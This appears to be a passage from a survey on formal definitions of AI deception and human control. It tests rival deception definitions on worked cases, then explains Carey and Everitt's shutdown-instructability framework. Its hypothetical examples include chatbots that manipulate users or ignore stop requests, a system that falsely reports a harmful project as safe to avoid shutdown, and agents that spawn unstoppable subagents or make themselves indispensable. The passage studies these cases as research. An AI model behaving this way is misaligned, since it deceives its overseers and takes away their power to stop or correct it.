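Other logics relax some of these restrictions. *Causal Kripke Models* (2023) combines Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of actual causation with possible worlds. *From Type to Token* (2026) describes a later version, by Wang and colleagues, as suited to uncertainty about which causal model applies. Khan and Soutchanski (2019), in *Towards A Logical Account of Epistemic Causality*, define what it means for an agent to know the causes of an event. In their example, a hacker corrupts a driverless car's collision system between two turns, and the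 second turn damages the car. If the system had been faulty from the start, the first turn would have done the damage, so the same sequence of events would have had a different cause. An agent who cannot rule out an earlier fault therefore does not know that the hacker was responsible. Khan and Soutchanski want agents to reason this way about each other's mental states. However, their account also uses knowledge, and they suggest adding beliefs that agents can revise as an extension.

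### Treating a belief as an effect

Deception requires someone to cause a belief, but the usual definition of actual causation does not cover this because it applies only to statements about the values of variables. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) removes the restriction by stating the definition for any framework that can evaluate counterfactuals. The test is still whether the effect would not have happened without the cause, perhaps with some other facts held as they were, but the cause and the effect can now be statements about beliefs, including beliefs about beliefs.

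Suppose a chatbot tells a user that closing the window will delete her work, and she comes to believe that the chatbot believes this. If the chatbot had kept quiet, a second chatbot would have convinced her that the first one believed it. She would have had the belief either way, but the first chatbot's message still caused it, because if we hold fixed the second chatbot's silence, she would not have had the belief without the message.

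The definition also handles Heidenreich's example of an estate agent who dresses as an expert. His clothes did not cause the customer's belief in his expertise, because the customer would have believed in it whatever he wore, even with the other events held as they were. Halpern and Pass do not say how beliefs respond to messages, so anyone who uses their definition must supply a theory of that. Halpern and Pass also accept that interventions on beliefs are hard to define.

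*A Causal Theory of Speech Acts* (Sakama, 2017) gives causal rules of this kind, which connect what people say with what they believe and what is true. The theory classifies an utterance separately by whether it is true and whether the speaker believes it, so what Sartre's prisoner says counts as true but untruthful. Later work developed the theory into an epistemic causal logic that does define deception, as an act by which one person causes another to have a false belief. The logic distinguishes deception by lying, bluffing, truthful telling and omission. It also covers indirect deception, in which false information passes from one person to another.

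This logic is the only hybrid described here that restates the definition of deception instead of supplying a language for it. It also changes the definition by no longer requiring intention, which only distinguishes intentional deception as a special case. A chatbot that passed on an outdated warning in good faith could therefore deceive its user under the general definition, but not under the causal definition, because it believed the warning. Even intentional deception has to succeed in this logic, so the AI in the evaluation game would not count as deceiving the human here either.

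## Test cases for deception: where the definitions agree and disagree

Published work covers only a few of the cases below. The other results are original derivations from the definitions, with invented numbers where a case needs them, and the table at the end marks the results that come from a source. Five tests are enough to bring out the main differences:

- Lying: the speaker says p, believes p is false, and intends the hearer to believe p.
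- Causal deception: S intentionally causes T's decision, T has a false behavioural belief, and S does not share it.
- O'Neill's deception: i intends j to believe p, i believes p is false, and j believes p.
- Skyrms's deception: a signal systematically moves the receiver's probabilities the wrong way, to the sender's benefit and the receiver's cost.
- Sobel's deception: another available message would have left the receiver with beliefs closer to the truth.

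### The war game and the reporting game

In the war game, a weak signaller S defends and the target T does not attack. Sahbane and colleagues count this as deception. Under Skyrms's test it is not even misinformation, because strong and weak signallers both defend, so the signal leaves T's probability that S is strong at 0.9.

Sobel's test gives the opposite result because it compares defending with retreating rather than with T's prior probabilities. T attacks if S retreats, which makes sense only if T then thinks S is at least as likely to be weak as strong. Retreating would therefore have led T to assign a probability of at least 0.5 to the truth, that S is weak, while defending leaves it at 0.1. With only two states, this difference is enough to make defending deceptive.

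Defending is not a statement, so it cannot be a lie. In a strict possible-worlds model, T considers both strength and weakness possible, so it has no belief about S's strength that could be false. If 90% confidence counts as belief, T believes that S is strong, but it believed this before S did anything. O'Neill's formula then holds because it does not depend on where the belief came from, even though S has at most kept a false belief in place.

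In the reporting game, suppose that X = 0 and Y = 1, and S falsely reports 1. T now gives probability 0.1 to X = 0, 0.9 to X = 1 and 0 to X = 2. T's probability for the true value falls from 1/3 to 0.1, a change of −1.74 bits. S gains from the false report and T loses its bet, so the signal is deceptive under Skyrms's test as well as the causal one. T's Brier score also worsens, from 0.67 to 1.62.

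The false report is not deceptive under Sobel's test. The honest report, 0, would have led T to assign probability 0.9 to the true value and 0.1 to X = 2, because S also reports 0 when X = 2 and Y = 1. The false report rules out X = 2, so it leaves T much worse informed in one respect but slightly better informed in another. Sobel's condition requires the alternative report to be better in every respect. If S had a report that T trusted completely, the false report would count as deceptive.

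The agreement between the causal test and the accuracy scores also depends on what counts as a state. If a state is a pair of values (X, Y), the actual state, (0, 1), has a probability of 1/30 before the report and 1/10 after it. The report rules out every pair except (0, 1) and (1, 0) and triples the probability of each, much as the firefly's flash raises the probabilities of both a mate and a predator. The false report now improves T's beliefs on the logarithmic score but still worsens them on the Brier score, and T loses its bet either way.

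### True statements that mislead and lies that come true

Heidenreich gives an example of deception with a true statement. An estate agent knows that the parquet in a flat is cheap. He truthfully tells a buyer that it shines, hoping she will conclude that it is good.

Suppose half of all floors are good, every good floor shines, a third of cheap floors also shine, and the agent always mentions a shine. Hearing about it raises the buyer's probability that the floor is good from 1/2 to 3/4. Assume she buys at 3/4 but would refuse a floor she knew was cheap. If the floor is in fact cheap, she acts on a false belief that the agent does not share, and he made the remark to get the sale. The remark is also deceptive under Skyrms's and Sobel's tests, since it lowers the probability she gives to the truth, and she would have inferred from silence that the floor was cheap. Every definition of deception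 covers this case, but the definition of lying does not.

Sartre's prisoner, by contrast, lies about where his comrade is but turns out to be right. The interrogators' belief is true, so the prisoner has not deceived them under the causal definition. Their probabilities have moved towards the truth, so he has not deceived them under Skyrms's or Sobel's definition either. O'Neill's formula still holds, because it does not require p to be false. In the game the prisoner believes he is playing, the comrade is somewhere else and all the causal conditions hold, so the prisoner has attempted to deceive them in the sense suggested earlier for the AI in the evaluation game.

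Sobel describes an experiment on how people use the word "lie", in which Coleman and Kay wrote eight stories, one for each combination of three features: the statement was false, the speaker believed it was false, and the speaker intended to deceive. All three features affected whether people called the statement a lie, but the speaker's belief mattered most. This result supports the logicians' choice to define lying by belief instead of truth. It does not show whether people would say that the prisoner *deceived* anyone.

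A double bluff also misleads with a true statement. Suppose a poker player is equally likely to have a strong or a weak hand. She claims to have a strong hand on 80% of her weak hands and 20% of her strong ones, and otherwise says nothing. Her opponent has noticed the pattern, so her claim lowers his probability that she is strong from 50% to 20%, and he calls her bet. When her hand is strong, her claim is true but still counts as deception under all four definitions. If she had said nothing, he would have thought her 80% likely to be strong and folded.

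Some logical definitions do not cover this case. The 2010 definition of deception by Sakama, Caminada and Herzig requires the speaker to intend the hearer to believe the message itself, which she does not want. Her claim does meet Meggle's 2000 definition, which, as Heidenreich describes it, requires only that the speaker send a message that the speaker expects to produce the false belief, and that the message does so.

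### Messages that change no decision

Suppose the estate agent lies about the quality of the parquet, but the customer is a skilled carpenter who can see what it is. He has not deceived her under any of the four definitions. He can still have intended to deceive her, because in his own model of the world the lie would have worked. The case fails to satisfy the causal definition only because the carpenter has no false belief.

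Heidenreich reports four definitions of deception that Firozabadi and others proposed in 1998. Two of them use an operator H_i, which means "i attempts to bring it about that". One of these two is B_i ¬p ∧ H_i B_j p, which means that i believes p is false and attempts to make j believe p. Heidenreich rejects both because they do not require the attempt to succeed, but this is an advantage for the corrigibility criterion, which forbids attempts to deceive.

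A lie can also be believed without changing what the listener does. The agent tells another buyer that he has been in the business for more than ten years, when he has just started. She believes him, but she would have bought the flat from anyone. Since her actions don't depend on his experience, she has no behavioural belief about it, and he has not deceived her under the causal definition. Under Skyrms's definition, his claim is misinformation but not deception, because he gains nothing from it. The claim is deceptive under O'Neill's and Sobel's definitions. Sobel gives a similar example from a formal game and calls it deception without consequences.

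The causal result could be a problem for human control of AI. A programmer might hold a false belief about a system's capabilities for months before the belief affects any decision, such as whether to release the system. Under the causal definition, the system has not deceived the programmer unless the analyst includes that later decision in the model. Sobel's definition would cover the false belief from the start.

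### Bullshit and silence

The estate agent tells every buyer that the previous tenants were happy, although he never met them. In fact they were miserable. Suppose a buyer believes him and would not have bought the flat if she had known the truth.

He has deceived her under the causal definition, which requires only that he not believe what she comes to believe, but not under O'Neill's, because he does not believe that the tenants were unhappy. He has not lied either. Van Ditmarsch points out that if bluffing meant not believing what one says, lying would be a kind of bluffing. The causal definition in effect treats lying and bluffing together. For a chatbot that produces plausible claims without any view about their truth, the choice of definition could determine whether most cases count as deception.

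The praise also misleads the buyer under Skyrms's test, but only because she does not know the agent's habits. If she knew that he praised every previous tenant, his words would not change her probabilities. As Fallis and Lewis note, a signal that senders use in every state is uninformative. The agent might still have a reason to keep praising tenants, because a buyer used to hearing praise could take its absence as a warning. The case then has the same structure as the war game, and the same definitions disagree about it.

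Now suppose the previous tenant left because of noisy neighbours. The buyer assumes the flat is quiet, and the agent, who never mentions neighbours to anyone, doesn't correct her. Telling her would lose the sale, but it would be just as good for him if the sale were guaranteed, so he intentionally causes her to buy by staying silent. She acts on a false belief that he doesn't share. He has deceived her under the causal definition, which does not require him to have caused that belief.

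O'Neill's formula holds for the same reason. But Heidenreich thinks a deceiver must supply some evidence for the false belief, and this agent has supplied none. Silence leaves the buyer's probabilities unchanged, so it isn't misinformation by Skyrms's test. Fallis and Lewis accept that withholding information sometimes misleads people, but they regard merely preventing someone from becoming better informed as sneaky, not deceptive. Under Sobel's definition, the silence is deceptive because the agent could have told the buyer about the neighbours.

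### Side effects and mimics

In the earlier example, a chatbot's sales pitch leads a customer to cancel her old insurance, wrongly believing that the new policy covers her car. Suppose every statement in the pitch is true, and that if she had known about the gap in cover, she would still have bought the new policy but kept the old one too.

The chatbot did not deceive her under Skyrms's definition, because it earns the same commission in either case and so does not benefit from her mistake. It did not deceive her under the causal definition either, because it did not intend the cancellation. Under Sobel's definition, which requires neither an intention nor a benefit, the pitch was deceptive because mentioning the gap would have left her better informed.

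The causal result depends on how the analyst sets up the model. Suppose a single variable records whether the customer refuses, adds the new policy, or switches to it. If the alternative is a pitch that mentions the gap, she adds the policy and the chatbot earns the same commission, so it does not intentionally cause her to switch. But if the alternative is no pitch, she refuses. Silence would be as profitable as the pitch if she were guaranteed to switch anyway, so the chatbot counts as intending the switch and deceiving her.

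In epistemic logic, the result depends on which worlds are compatible with the chatbot's intentions. If the customer misunderstands her cover in all of them, the chatbot intends the misunderstanding. A side effect that is inevitable in the model therefore counts as intended. This resembles oblique intent, which Ward and colleagues leave out.

Mimicry raises a more basic question about what could have the intention to deceive. Kerr and Scharp (2020), in *The Information in Emotion Communication*, object, like Skyrms, that requiring intention would exclude deception by simple animals. The causal definition is less restrictive than it looks, because Sahbane and colleagues treat a system as an agent if it would adapt its policy when its actions influenced the world differently. A single *Photuris* firefly would probably keep flashing even if her prey came to her anyway, but over many generations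 natural selection might remove the useless flash. The causal definition could therefore apply to the lineage, even if not to the insect.

Skyrms counts the mimic's signal as deceptive, but Sobel's definition does not if every predator flashes. In that case, a male who saw no flash would conclude that no predator was there, so the mimic has no other signal that would leave him better informed about her.

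### A bribe that counts as deception

The causal definition can also count a case as deception when S has given T no misleading information. Suppose S can openly pay T 3 to stay away, instead of defending or retreating. Attacking is worth 1 to T if S is strong and 5 if S is weak, and staying away without payment is worth nothing. Being left alone is worth 5 to S, so S pays whether it is strong or weak. T knows only that nine in ten signallers are strong.

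| What T has observed | Value of attacking | Value of taking the money |
|---|---|---|
| Only the payment | 1.4 | 3 |
| S is strong | 1 | 3 |
| S is weak | 5 | 3 |

T takes the money, as it would if it had observed that S was strong. If it had observed that S was weak, it would have attacked. By the behavioural test, T therefore believes that S is strong, which is false when S is weak. A weak S does not share this belief, because it has observed its own weakness.

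The test for the required intention compares always paying, which is worth 2 to S, with paying only when strong. Paying only when strong is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, because T then attacks a weak S. If T were certain to leave a weak S alone, this policy would be worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.3, and S would prefer it to always paying. S therefore intentionally causes T to hold back when S is weak. All three conditions hold, so under the definition S deceives T about its strength by always paying.

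The result is different if the only alternative is never paying. That policy is worth 0. It would be worth 4.5, which is more than 2, if T were certain to leave a strong S alone, but only 0.5 if T were certain to leave a weak S alone. The minimality condition therefore leaves out the setting where S is weak, and S has not deceived T. This avoids the unwanted result, but only because weak signallers are rare. The definition needs just one suitable alternative, so an analyst who included both policies in the reference set would still have to call the bribe deception.

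Whether S deceives T also depends on the size of the payment. Between 1.4 and 5, T behaves as in the table. Above 5, as in the earlier example of a very large payment, T has no belief about S's strength, so S has not deceived it. It is hard to see why a larger payment should make S less deceptive.

Requiring S to cause T's false belief does not exclude the bribe if the belief is behavioural. Without the payment, T would attack whether S was strong or weak, so it would have no belief about S's strength. The payment makes S's strength relevant to T's decision, and so causes the belief without giving T any information.

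A condition based on probabilities works better. Sobel notes that a sender cannot deceive a receiver whose beliefs do not depend on the message. The causal definition could therefore also require that S had another act available that would have made T give the false proposition a lower probability, assuming that T interpreted S's acts in the same way. This excludes the bribe if T would think S 90% likely to be strong whether or not S paid. The war game still counts as deception, because retreating would have made T think that S was probably weak. The false report in the reporting game also counts, because an honest report would have ruled out the value that T bet on.

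The extra condition brings probabilities into a definition that was meant to depend only on behaviour, but an observer could estimate T's probabilities by offering it bets on S's strength. In the war game, T would accept different odds after seeing S defend than after seeing it retreat. In the bribery case, the payment would not change the odds T would accept.

Some people may not want to exclude every such bribe, because S depends on T's ignorance. T would attack if it knew S was weak. If S could also have revealed its weakness to T, the case would be like the estate agent's silence about the neighbours, and the extra condition would no longer exclude it.

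### Three sources of disagreement

Some of the disagreements come from different ideas of belief. Fallis and Lewis point out that a big bet at poker can work without convincing anyone, if it creates enough doubt to make the opponent fold. Suppose the bet raises the opponent's probability that the bettor's hand is strong from 0.3 to 0.5, and the opponent folds. By the behavioural test, he fully believes that the hand is strong, because he acts as if he had seen that it was. In a possible-worlds model, he believes neither that it is strong nor that it is weak, because he considers both possible. In a probabilistic model, his confidence has risen by 0.2. The probabilistic description seems the most accurate, but the analyst has to find out the probabilities.

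The definitions also differ over whether deception requires an intention. Lying requires an intention but no result, so it includes the failed lie to the carpenter. Skyrms's and Sobel's definitions require a result but no intention, while the causal definition and O'Neill's require both. Skyrms's benefit condition partly substitutes for an intention, which is why his definition and the causal one agree about the insurance pitch. But Fallis and Lewis accept that people occasionally deceive others without benefiting, and that a definition based on payoffs may not cover these cases.

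The remaining disagreements depend on what each definition compares the act with. Skyrms compares the receiver's probabilities after a signal with those before it. Sobel compares the signal with other messages, and the causal definition compares the agent's policy with a reference policy. Sakama and Caminada's logical classification distinguishes giving the hearer a false belief from preserving one she already had. These choices explain the different results for the war game and the silent estate agent.

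Kerr and Scharp contrast someone who acts sad at a funeral without feeling sad with someone who does the same at a party. They leave open whether the funeral guest is deceiving anyone, since social rules require guests to look sad. The answer can depend on the comparison a test uses. If everyone at a funeral looks sad, the guest's expression carries no information, so it cannot mislead anyone under Skyrms's test. But looking sad is deceptive under Sobel's test if a cheerful expression would have revealed the guest's real feelings. At the party, the same sad expression would mislead people under both tests.

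No comparison is right for every purpose. In one of Fallis and Lewis's mating games, a female who sometimes gives a false signal gets an average payoff of 8.3, while she would get 6 if she always revealed her type and 12 if she never revealed anything. Her strategy looks like profitable deception compared with full honesty, but like a mistake compared with saying nothing. Fallis and Lewis suggest that the right description may depend on what she was doing before. Someone testing an AI system also has to choose a comparison, and full honesty is the natural one for a system that is supposed to keep its programmers informed.

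In the table, an asterisk marks a result that a source states for that case or a similar one. The causal column uses an honest policy for comparison, and in O'Neill's column, strong confidence counts as belief.

| Case | Lie | Causal | O'Neill | Skyrms | Sobel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak signaller defends in the war game | No | Yes* | Yes | No | Yes |
| False report in the reporting game | Yes | Yes* | Yes | Yes | No |
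| True remark about cheap parquet | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lie that turns out to be true | Yes* | No | Yes | No | No |
| Double bluff | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lie that the carpenter sees through | Yes* | No | No* | No | No* |
| Boast that affects no decision | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes* |
| Bullshit that the buyer believes | No* | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Silence about noisy neighbours | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes* |
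| Insurance pitch with an unwanted side effect | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Firefly mimicry | No | Only for the lineage | No | Yes* | No |
| Bribe of 3 from a weak signaller | No | Yes | Depends on the intentions assigned to S | No | No |

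## Human control defined in causal diagrams

A chatbot can be non-deceptive by every test in the table above and still ignore a user who asks it to stop. Carey and Everitt define human control using the same kind of causal model that Ward and colleagues use to define deception. They consider only requests to shut down, because a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further correction. An analyst can treat a longer interaction as a series of such problems, one for each moment at which the system could stop.

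### The shutdown problem

A *shutdown problem* is a structural causal influence model with one agent, two decisions and a causal path through five variables:

```
  D1 ----> H ----> D2 ----> S ----> U
```

- D1 is what the agent does before the human decides whether to stop it.
- H is the human's request. H = 0 asks the agent to shut down, and H = 1 lets it continue.
- D2 is the agent's response.
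- S records whether the agent has shut down (S = 0), along with any subagents it has created.
- U is the human's utility, which may differ from whatever the agent was trained to maximise. Zero is a neutral level.

The model may contain other variables and arrows, such as an arrow directly from D1 to S. The human's request can follow any rule, so she may be irrational, inattentive or manipulated.

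Carey and Everitt separate the shutdown event S from the decision to obey, D2, because either can happen without the other. If the agent used D1 to create subagents that nobody can stop, it may choose to obey and still fail to shut down. A human can also shut down a robot by pulling its plug, whatever the robot decides.

Shutdown can be hard to define. Abruptly switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and switching off one that has passed its work to other agents may achieve nothing. Carey and Everitt suggest that the agent would ideally stop influencing the world and hand control back responsibly.

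### Obedience, vigilance and caution

An agent's policy solves the shutdown problem if it is *beneficial*, meaning that the human's expected utility is at least zero. Carey and Everitt give three conditions that together guarantee this. The first is *obedience*:

> P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

An obedient agent is certain to shut down if an outside intervention sets the human's request to "shut down". The definition uses an intervention because an agent could prevent the human from ever asking. Such an agent never ignores a request, since none is made, but it is obedient only if it would have shut down had she asked.

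*Vigilance* concerns the human. Let x stand for everything she can observe when she decides whether to ask, and let U_{S=0} be the utility she would get if the agent were made to shut down. She is vigilant if

> H = 0 whenever E[U | x] < E[U_{S=0} | x].

In other words, the human asks for shutdown whenever she can expect to do worse without it. The left-hand side of the inequality uses the agent's actual policy, including how it will respond to her. She may ask more often than necessary, so a human who always asks is vigilant however little she knows. Knowing more about what the agent will do lets her make fewer unnecessary requests.

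The last condition, *caution*, requires that shutting the agent down would leave the human no worse off than neutral, on average:

> E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0

Without caution, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Caution also covers harm that the agent does before anyone can stop it. If D1 lowers the human's utility by 5 and shutdown cannot undo the damage, E[U_{S=0}] is −5.

A policy is *shutdown instructable* if it is obedient and cautious, and ensures that the human is vigilant with probability one. It is *weakly* shutdown instructable if it is cautious and ensures vigilance but is obedient only *on distribution*, meaning it never ignores a request the human actually makes.

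### Why the conditions guarantee a benefit

Carey and Everitt prove that every shutdown instructable policy is beneficial. A slightly simplified version of their proof goes as follows.

1. Suppose there were a situation x in which the human could expect to do worse than if the agent were made to shut down.
2. By vigilance, she would ask for shutdown in that situation. By obedience, the agent would then shut down.
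3. She would therefore get exactly what she would get from a forced shutdown, which contradicts step 1. So there is no such situation, and E[U | x] ≥ E[U_{S=0} | x] for every x that can occur.
4. Averaging over all the situations gives E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}]. Both sides use the same probabilities for x, because shutdown comes after the human's observations and cannot change them.
5. By caution, E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0, so E[U] ≥ 0.

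Step 2 fails if the human is not vigilant, because she may not ask the agent to shut down, or if the agent is not obedient, because it may not comply. Without caution, the proof still shows in step 4 that the outcome is at least as good as shutdown, but shutdown itself may be terrible. The proof uses only requests that the human actually makes, so weak shutdown instructability is enough to guarantee a benefit.

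### Four policies for the chatbot

Carey and Everitt illustrate the conditions with a version of the chatbot that can both manipulate its user and ignore her. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, a thesis that reprints the paper, gives the equations. The user values the conversation (L = 1) or does not (L = 0), with equal probability. If the chatbot leaves her alone, she asks it to stop only when L = 0. If it manipulates her, she does the opposite. The chatbot then decides whether to stop, and its decision determines S. Her utility is

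> U = S(2L − 1),

so she gains 1 from continuing a conversation she values, loses 1 from continuing one she does not, and gets 0 if the chatbot stops.

Carey and Everitt discuss two policies, "respect and obey" and "manipulate and invert". The second manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what she asks. The table adds the other two combinations.

| Policy | User who values the conversation | User who does not | Expected utility | Obedient? | User vigilant? |
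|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect and obey | Does not ask; it continues (+1) | Asks; it stops (0) | 1/2 | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulate and obey | Asks; it stops (0) | Does not ask; it continues (−1) | −1/2 | Yes | No |
| Respect and invert | Does not ask; it stops (0) | Asks; it continues (−1) | −1/2 | No | Yes |
| Manipulate and invert | Asks; it continues (+1) | Does not ask; it stops (0) | 1/2 | No | Yes |

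Only "respect and obey" is shutdown instructable. "Manipulate and obey" shows what can go wrong without vigilance, and "respect and invert" shows what can go wrong without obedience. All four policies are cautious because stopping does the user no harm. Suppose the chatbot had locked away her files, so that stopping it would leave her utility 3 below neutral and letting it continue would leave it 1 below. She would be right not to ask it to stop, so even an obedient chatbot would leave her worse off than neutral.

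"Manipulate and invert" gives both kinds of user what "respect and obey" gives them. The user also counts as vigilant under the formula. When she does not value the conversation, she fails to ask the chatbot to stop, but it stops anyway, so she would gain nothing by asking. The policy is not shutdown instructable because it fails the obedience test, since the chatbot always continues under do(H = 0). Channel capacity, by contrast, is the same for a system that follows every instruction and one that always does the opposite.

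The arrows in the diagram don't distinguish these policies either, because they show only that S may respond to H, not whether it responds in the right direction. Carey lists this among the limits of the graphical approach, since obedience, vigilance and caution all depend on exactly how one variable responds to another. A designer can still sometimes rule out an instrumental control incentive from the arrows alone.

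### Shutting down without being asked

Shutdown instructability requires constant supervision, which may be impractical. Carey and Everitt therefore define an alternative, in which the agent works out for itself when to stop. A policy is *shutdown aligned* if, for every situation x that can occur,

> P(S = 0 | x) = 1 whenever E[U | x] < E[U_{S=0} | x].

Shutdown alignment is the vigilance condition with the agent's shutdown in place of the human's request. A cautious, shutdown-aligned policy is beneficial by the same proof, since step 2 follows directly from the definition. Every shutdown-instructable policy is also shutdown aligned, but the converse is false. For example, "manipulate and invert" is shutdown aligned because it always stops when stopping would make the user better off, but it never does so at her request.

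Carey and Everitt's Theorem 10 gives conditions under which an aligned agent must be weakly shutdown instructable after all:

- **No indiscriminate shutdown:** the agent does not always shut down.
- **Control of shutdown:** the agent's decision D2 determines whether it shuts down.
- **Uncertainty:** if there is any chance that the human asks for shutdown or is not vigilant, then whatever the agent observes before D2, there is some chance that she would be better off if it shut down.
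- **Caution:** shutdown would leave the human no worse off than neutral, on average.

The idea behind the theorem is that when a human asks an agent to stop and the agent cannot rule out that she is right, it has to stop if it must be certain of stopping whenever it needs to. "Manipulate and invert" avoids this conclusion because the agent has no such uncertainty. The chatbot knows that it has manipulated the user, so when she asks it to stop, it can be sure that she values the conversation.

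However, the uncertainty condition is much stronger than this argument requires. "Respect and obey" also violates it, because when a user who has not been manipulated lets the conversation continue, the chatbot can be sure that she values it. The theorem's proof shows that if there is any chance of a request, the condition implies that shutdown might be better whatever the agent observes. An agent that does not always shut down will therefore sometimes continue when it should have stopped, so it is not shutdown aligned. Taken literally, the theorem applies only to aligned agents whose human never asks for shutdown, and these are obedient on distribution only because they receive no requests. To capture the informal argument, the condition would have to apply separately to each observation, requiring uncertainty only where the agent has seen a request.

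### What if the human had wanted something else?

An agent that does what a person wants may do so only because her wishes happen to suit it. Alex Turner proposed *non-obstruction* as a test of whether she is in control. An agent passes if it would leave her no worse off than shutdown would, even if her goals were different. Turner suggested that non-obstruction is an underlying reason for wanting corrigible systems, and Michael Dennis suggested in reply that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve it.

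To make these suggestions precise, Carey and Everitt say that a policy *weakly outperforms shutdown* if

> E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}].

The inequality must allow equality, as it does in Carey's thesis. An agent that always shuts down leaves the human as well off as shutdown would, so it would fail a strict version of the test even though it does not obstruct anyone.

A policy is *non-obstructive* with respect to a list of changes in the human if it weakly outperforms shutdown after each of them. The agent's policy stays the same, but each change gives the human a new utility function and may also give her a new rule for making requests, since someone with different goals may ask for different things.

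Only an agent that always shuts down could pass this test for every possible change. With any other agent, the human might come to hate what it is doing but never ask it to stop. Carey and Everitt therefore consider only *vigilance-preserving* changes, after which the human is still vigilant in every setting where she was vigilant before. They prove that a policy passes the test for every such change if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance (Theorem 14).

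One direction follows from the earlier proof. If the policy ensured vigilance before the change, it still does so afterwards. It also remains obedient, because obedience concerns what happens when someone sets H from outside, which overrides any new rule for making requests. Steps 1 to 4 then show that the policy weakly outperforms shutdown.

Carey and Everitt also show the converse, that if either property is missing, some change will expose the failure. If the human is not always vigilant, they give her a new utility function with a large penalty whenever the agent continues in a situation where she should have asked it to stop. If the agent is not obedient, they choose a situation in which it might ignore a request, make her ask for shutdown there, and add a large penalty for being ignored. In both cases, they can make the penalty so large that shutdown would have been better.

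The theorem shows why obedience must cover requests the human never makes. She might have made them if her goals had been different, and she does not control an agent that would have ignored them.

"Manipulate and invert" fails the test. Suppose the user stops caring about the conversation and only wants the chatbot to obey her, gaining 1 if it does and losing 1 if it does not. Her rule for making requests stays the same, so she still meets the formula for vigilance. Because the chatbot always does the opposite of what she asks, she always loses 1. If it always shut down, it would match her request half the time and she would average 0, so the policy does worse than shutdown. Carey and Everitt use this example to prove Proposition 15, that shutdown alignment does not imply non-obstruction under vigilance-preserving changes. "Respect and obey" would earn the same user 1 every time.

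Theorem 14 supports Turner's and Dennis's suggestions only in part. It leaves out caution, so a non-obstructive agent can still make itself indispensable. It also covers only vigilance-preserving changes, which excludes some of the cases in which control is most at risk, such as when a person's new goals conflict with a plan that she does not understand well enough to stop.

The theorem also covers changes in the human but not in the agent's surroundings. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, study changes in the surroundings using a simpler notion of safety, in which the agent only has to reach a shutdown state it cannot leave. Suppose every policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best possible takes fewer than N steps on average to shut down. They prove that in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy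 within ε/2 of the best possible takes fewer than N + 1 steps on average, provided it does not "play dead" by moving to a state that only resembles shutdown.

Gunter and colleagues describe shutdown instructability as stronger and more nuanced than their own property. An agent can meet their definition even if it resists shutdown for a time or improperly influences the decision to shut it down, as long as it shuts down later. Carey and Everitt exclude both behaviours, but they do not prove that shutdown instructability would still hold after a small change in the environment.

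### Comparison with the four criteria for corrigibility

Carey and Everitt present shutdown instructability as a variant of corrigibility. The first criterion of Soares and colleagues is that the agent should tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. Obedience corresponds to this criterion but covers only turning the agent off. An obedient agent must also ensure that a shutdown request leads to shutdown, so it has to keep the shutdown mechanism working, as the third criterion requires. The model includes the fourth criterion, about subagents, because S = 0 requires them to shut down too.

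The second criterion forbids the agent to manipulate or deceive its programmers, and here the correspondence is much looser. Carey and Everitt argue that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance cannot avoid shutdown by using threats, deceiving the human or withholding information. They accept that it could still manipulate her in other ways, such as influencing her mood, preferences or instructions about other matters, as long as it did enough good to compensate. For example, it could cure cancer while manipulating her into giving it more computing power, and she would have no reason to shut it down. It could even manipulate her into being vigilant.

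However, their claim about deception to avoid shutdown is too strong, because vigilance depends on what the human can observe. In an invented example, an AI system is running a project for a user. The project's value to her is −1 with probability 0.1 and 1 otherwise, and only the system knows which. She will ask it to stop only if it reports that the project is harmful. The system is rewarded for continuing, so it always reports that the project is safe.

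The report gives her no information, so she expects to gain 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 by letting the system continue. She has no reason to ask it to stop, so she still counts as vigilant if she doesn't. If the system would stop on request, and stopping would do her no harm, it is shutdown instructable. But this case has the same structure as the war game. Compared with an honest policy, the system reports that a harmful project is safe in order to stop her from shutting it down, and she acts on a false belief that the system does not share. By the causal definition, the system deceives her whenever the project is harmful. Honest reports would raise her expected utility to 0.9, but shutdown instructability guarantees only that her expected utility will not fall below zero.

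The definition also permits deception that makes the human ask for shutdown too often. A chatbot could frighten all its users into switching it off by telling them falsehoods about itself, and every user would count as vigilant. The definition permits failed attempts at deception as well, since a human who sees through a lie can remain vigilant.

These gaps result partly from defining control by the agent's behaviour and its consequences. Carey and Everitt accept that formalising the second criterion directly would probably require a definition of intention, such as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's, but they prefer a definition that is easier to test. Obedience is the easiest to test, because an evaluator can issue a request and see what happens. To test for vigilance and caution, the evaluator must also know what is good for the human.

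### Does the definition require knowing too much?

Because vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility, a developer may be unable to use them in practice. Carey and Everitt raise this objection when they propose an algorithm based on their definition. The algorithm maximises any reward the developer chooses, subject to obedience, vigilance and caution. If any policy satisfies these constraints, the algorithm will find one that is shutdown instructable.

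To check the constraints, however, the developer needs an accurate model of the environment and the human's utility function U. A developer who had both could build an agent that maximised U, and people would have little need to instruct it. Soares and colleagues wanted corrigibility to protect people when developers get the utility function wrong, so a method that requires the right one defeats much of the purpose. Carey and Everitt note only that instructability might still help with non-obstruction, for instance if the human's goals later changed.

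Their main reply is that developers can pursue vigilance and caution without fully knowing U. To help a human stay vigilant, AI advisers could debate a plan's merits in front of her, or developers could train the agent to explain its plan's consequences. Indifference methods, which the next section describes, might remove incentives to lie, and tools for interpreting a system's internals might detect lies. To encourage caution, developers could penalise actions with large or irreversible effects. On this view, the formal definition is useful because it specifies what these methods must achieve.

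This is a reasonable defence of the definition, but not of the algorithm, which still needs U as an input. The objection is less serious for vigilance than it appears, because vigilance depends only on whether stopping is better than continuing. A user may know that she wants a conversation to end even if she can't write down everything she values. It is harder for the agent to ensure with probability one that she makes the right request, as it must, including in situations that it understands much better than she does.

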